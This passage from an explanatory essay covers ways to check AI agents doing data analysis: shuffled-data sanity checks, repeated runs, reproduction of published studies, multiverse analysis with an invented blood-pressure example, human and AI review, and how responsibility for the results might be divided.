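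*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski et al., 2026) reports this kind of trial on 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The researchers shuffled every column and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its average answer on the shuffled data was between 7 and 32, so it usually concluded, correctly, that the data showed no relationship. Sometimes, however, it gave a strong yes because it had misunderstood statistical significance or had tried several tests and relied on the smallest p-value.

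Planting a known effect in realistic data is a harder test. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) disguised well-known data on a job-training programme and shifted the true effect by known amounts. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift, so it was not just repeating the published answer. But even a version with detailed built-in guidance had a median error of 19% with one comparison group and 52% with another. When the model wrote its own analysis without that guidance, its error was not reliably smaller than the effect.

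Organisations can test a model on past analyses that their staff have already checked, as Nesta did. In Nesta's trials, every run combined spreadsheets correctly when no definition had changed, and every run beat the human benchmark on a prediction task. On complex problems that needed knowledge of the subject, only about 20% to 30% of runs succeeded. An organisation can use such results to decide which work to delegate, and repeat the trials when a new model comes out.

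### How many runs are enough?

If one run in five reaches another conclusion, ten runs will all agree 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and fourteen will all agree 4% of the time. More generally, if a share q of runs reaches another conclusion, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more runs that differ, a user needs five runs if half of all runs differ, 14 if one in five does and 29 if one in ten does. Even if ten runs all agree, as many as a quarter of future runs could plausibly differ. A non-expert can do this check, but should start a new conversation for each run so that the model can't see its earlier answers.

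Rewolinski and colleagues also changed details that should not matter. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, shuffled the names, or began the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes or no. They ran each of these five versions 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, for 200 runs per dataset.

Their first check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The second measures how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlap:

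overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

Here f and g describe how often the agent gives each answer x on the real and shuffled data. If an agent that could answer only yes or no said yes 70% of the time on real data and 10% on shuffled data, the overlap would be 0.1 for yes plus 0.3 for no, or 0.4. An overlap of 0 means the agent never gives the same answer on real and shuffled data, and 1 means it gives each answer equally often on both. Rewolinski and colleagues required an overlap below 0.2. The table shows four of the 11 datasets.

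| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | First only |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with age and culture? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

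A yes was well supported for five of the 11 datasets, although a single run could give a yes for any of them. Failing the checks does not prove that the agent made a mistake. On five of the other six datasets, its average answer was no, which may be correct. The schools question is more worrying, because the average answer was slightly higher than for mortgages but the agent separated real data from noise less clearly. The cut-off of 0.2 is also debatable.

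For eight of the datasets, 5 to 10 runs on the real data nearly always gave the same verdict as all 100. The mortgage question needed about 100 runs, so a few runs can mislead when the evidence is close. Asking the agent how stable its conclusion was did not help much, because its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual results (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

### Agents that redo published work

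An organisation can also have an agent redo someone else's finished analysis. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* tried this on 180 published studies in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 received each paper, its main claim and a dataset, but not the original code. It analysed each study five times, and the researchers took the majority conclusion and the average effect.

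For 11 studies, no run gave a usable effect estimate. For the other 169, the agent reached the published conclusion 80% of the time, but its estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect only 24% of the time. GPT-5.5 and an open-weight model, GLM-5.1, had similar results.

On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the agent agreed with the published conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for people. This does not show that the agent is more accurate, because it was instructed to test the paper's claim using the paper itself, while people were free to take another approach. A reanalysis that repeats the original mistake also counts as agreement.

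The researchers call their method a screening tool, not a substitute for expert judgement. A screen based on the exact effect would have flagged three-quarters of the studies, too many to be useful. One based on the conclusion would have flagged a fifth. Some of those would be false alarms, partly because the agent analysed data from later replications when a study's original data were unavailable.

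Taking a majority vote also hides disagreement. If each run independently has a 20% chance of differing from the usual conclusion, the majority of five runs will match that conclusion 94% of the time, but all five will match it only 33% of the time. A user should therefore report how the runs split as well as the majority conclusion.

### Reporting a multiverse of twelve analyses

Repeated runs show what a model tends to choose, but may never reveal a good alternative. Nesta asked Claude to estimate the effects of features of a survey. Every run in the programming language R reported effects for individuals, and every run in Python reported effects for the population, apparently because of the most popular software in each language. Someone who repeated the request only in R would have seen every run agree, with no sign that population effects were an option.

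A multiverse analysis deliberately runs every combination of the alternative choices. Suppose a clinic randomly gives the tablets to half of a larger group of patients. Three rules for outliers, two tests and two sets of covariates (the variables the analysis adjusts for) make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. The table gives invented results. Each cell shows how many points lower blood pressure was with the tablets, followed by the p-value.

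| Test and covariates | Keep all readings | Remove extreme readings | Cap extreme readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, age and sex | 4.1 (0.03) | 3.9 (0.03) | 4.0 (0.02) |
| Ordinary regression, age, sex and starting pressure | 3.8 (0.004) | 3.7 (0.004) | 3.7 (0.003) |
| Rank-based regression, age and sex | 3.2 (0.09) | 3.1 (0.08) | 3.2 (0.08) |
| Rank-based regression, age, sex and starting pressure | 3.5 (0.01) | 3.4 (0.01) | 3.5 (0.01) |

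A good report would state that blood pressure was lower with the tablets in all twelve analyses, by 3.1 to 4.1 points, and that the difference was significant in nine. It would also state that the three exceptions all used the rank-based test without adjusting for starting pressure, and that the rule for outliers never changed the conclusion. Readers can then see that the estimates barely differ and which choices affect the conclusion.

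All twelve analyses use the same patients, so they are not independent, and nine significant results out of twelve do not mean a 75% chance that the tablets work. The fraction also depends on which analyses are included. If the clinic added a third set of covariates and all six new analyses were significant, the count would rise to 15 of 18, or 83%, without any new evidence about the tablets.

A statistician might also prefer some rows to others. In a randomised trial, adjusting for a measurement taken before treatment makes the estimate more precise without biasing it, and all six analyses that do this agree. But the clinic should decide which rows it prefers before seeing the table.

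A non-expert can ask an agent to run all twelve but may not know which options belong on the list. The output of a multiverse also quickly becomes too large for people to review, as Rewolinski and colleagues note. For example, five choices with four options each make 1,024 analyses.

### Review by a person

A statistician can notice problems that the earlier checks miss. Even if the nurse committed to a plan, kept a perfect log and got the same answer in every run, the before-and-after readings could not show that the tablets caused the fall.

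The statistician needs to see the code as well as the plan. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* recommends checking the formula, the rules for including patients and the number of rows directly. In that study, a researcher with six years' experience reviewed the code, and the person who had done the original analysis confirmed the findings. Few users have such help, but an organisation could have a statistician review a random sample of its analyses. This works best for errors the model repeats, because finding one can reveal the same error in every analysis where the model made the same choice.

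Reviewing each stage helps only if the reviewer questions the right things. Rodis reviewed each stage of a trial run that used Gemini 3.0 Pro to look for electricity theft among 1,234,509 customer accounts in Greece. The model proposed grouping accounts by location, consumption pattern, installation type and events such as disconnections. It chose k-means for the first two and k-prototypes, a variant for mixed data, for the third.

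Rodis then asked for one overall rating that would be high for accounts that several methods rated as risky. The model decided that an account would get a vote for each method that put it at or above the 80th percentile of risk, that all votes would count equally, and that the average risk score would be used only to break ties.

Rodis had the model revise code that did not use a graphics processor, code that needed too much memory, and a final report in the wrong form. These changes made the programs run and produced the requested file. Rodis wanted to intervene as little as possible and does not report testing another cut-off, voting rule or set of clustering options.

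The only check on the results was to see where the confirmed theft cases fell. Entries with at least one vote made up 39% of the final list and contained 88% of the confirmed cases on it. However, this check was partly circular, because the model had used the same cases to decide which clusters were risky. Hiding half of the confirmed cases from the model until the end would have been a fairer test and would not have required a statistician.

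The untested choices made a large difference. With a threshold of one vote, the power company would have about 741,000 entries to inspect. Raising the threshold to two votes would cut that to about 29,000, but these would include only 8% of the confirmed cases. A manager at the company could have questioned that trade-off without knowing how k-means works.

AI reviewers are cheaper than statisticians but may miss the same errors as the analyst. In Eigner and colleagues' system, the same AI writes the code for two separate statistical programs. If the programs agree, the calculation is probably right, but the AI may have misread the question in the same way both times. Eigner and colleagues suggest having a different model or a person repeat part of the audit. Even a careful audit can pass two sound analyses with opposite conclusions, as reviewers did with the immigration data, so a result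 that passes is not necessarily the only reasonable one. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* adds that a significant result on a single dataset is not verification.

### Who should answer for the result?

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the American research institute Ai2, draws on interviews with 17 scientists and holds that scientists remain responsible for tasks they delegate. That is fair to people who could have judged the method themselves. But a non-expert can't honestly vouch for a choice they can't assess, and their sign-off would give others false confidence.

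It makes more sense to divide responsibility according to what each person can judge. The nurse should be responsible for the research question, the accuracy of the readings, and facts such as whether both sets of readings came from the same patients. A statistician who approves the analysis should be responsible for the method and the code. If the hospital uses the result to change treatment, it should be responsible for that decision and for making sure that someone competent checked the analysis first. An AI reviewer's approval can't relieve any of them of responsibility.

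*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that ties technical decisions to named owners, approvals and limits on use. For the nurse's analysis, this might take only one line stating that the nurse confirmed the data, nobody has reviewed the method, and the result is suitable only for deciding whether to run a larger study.
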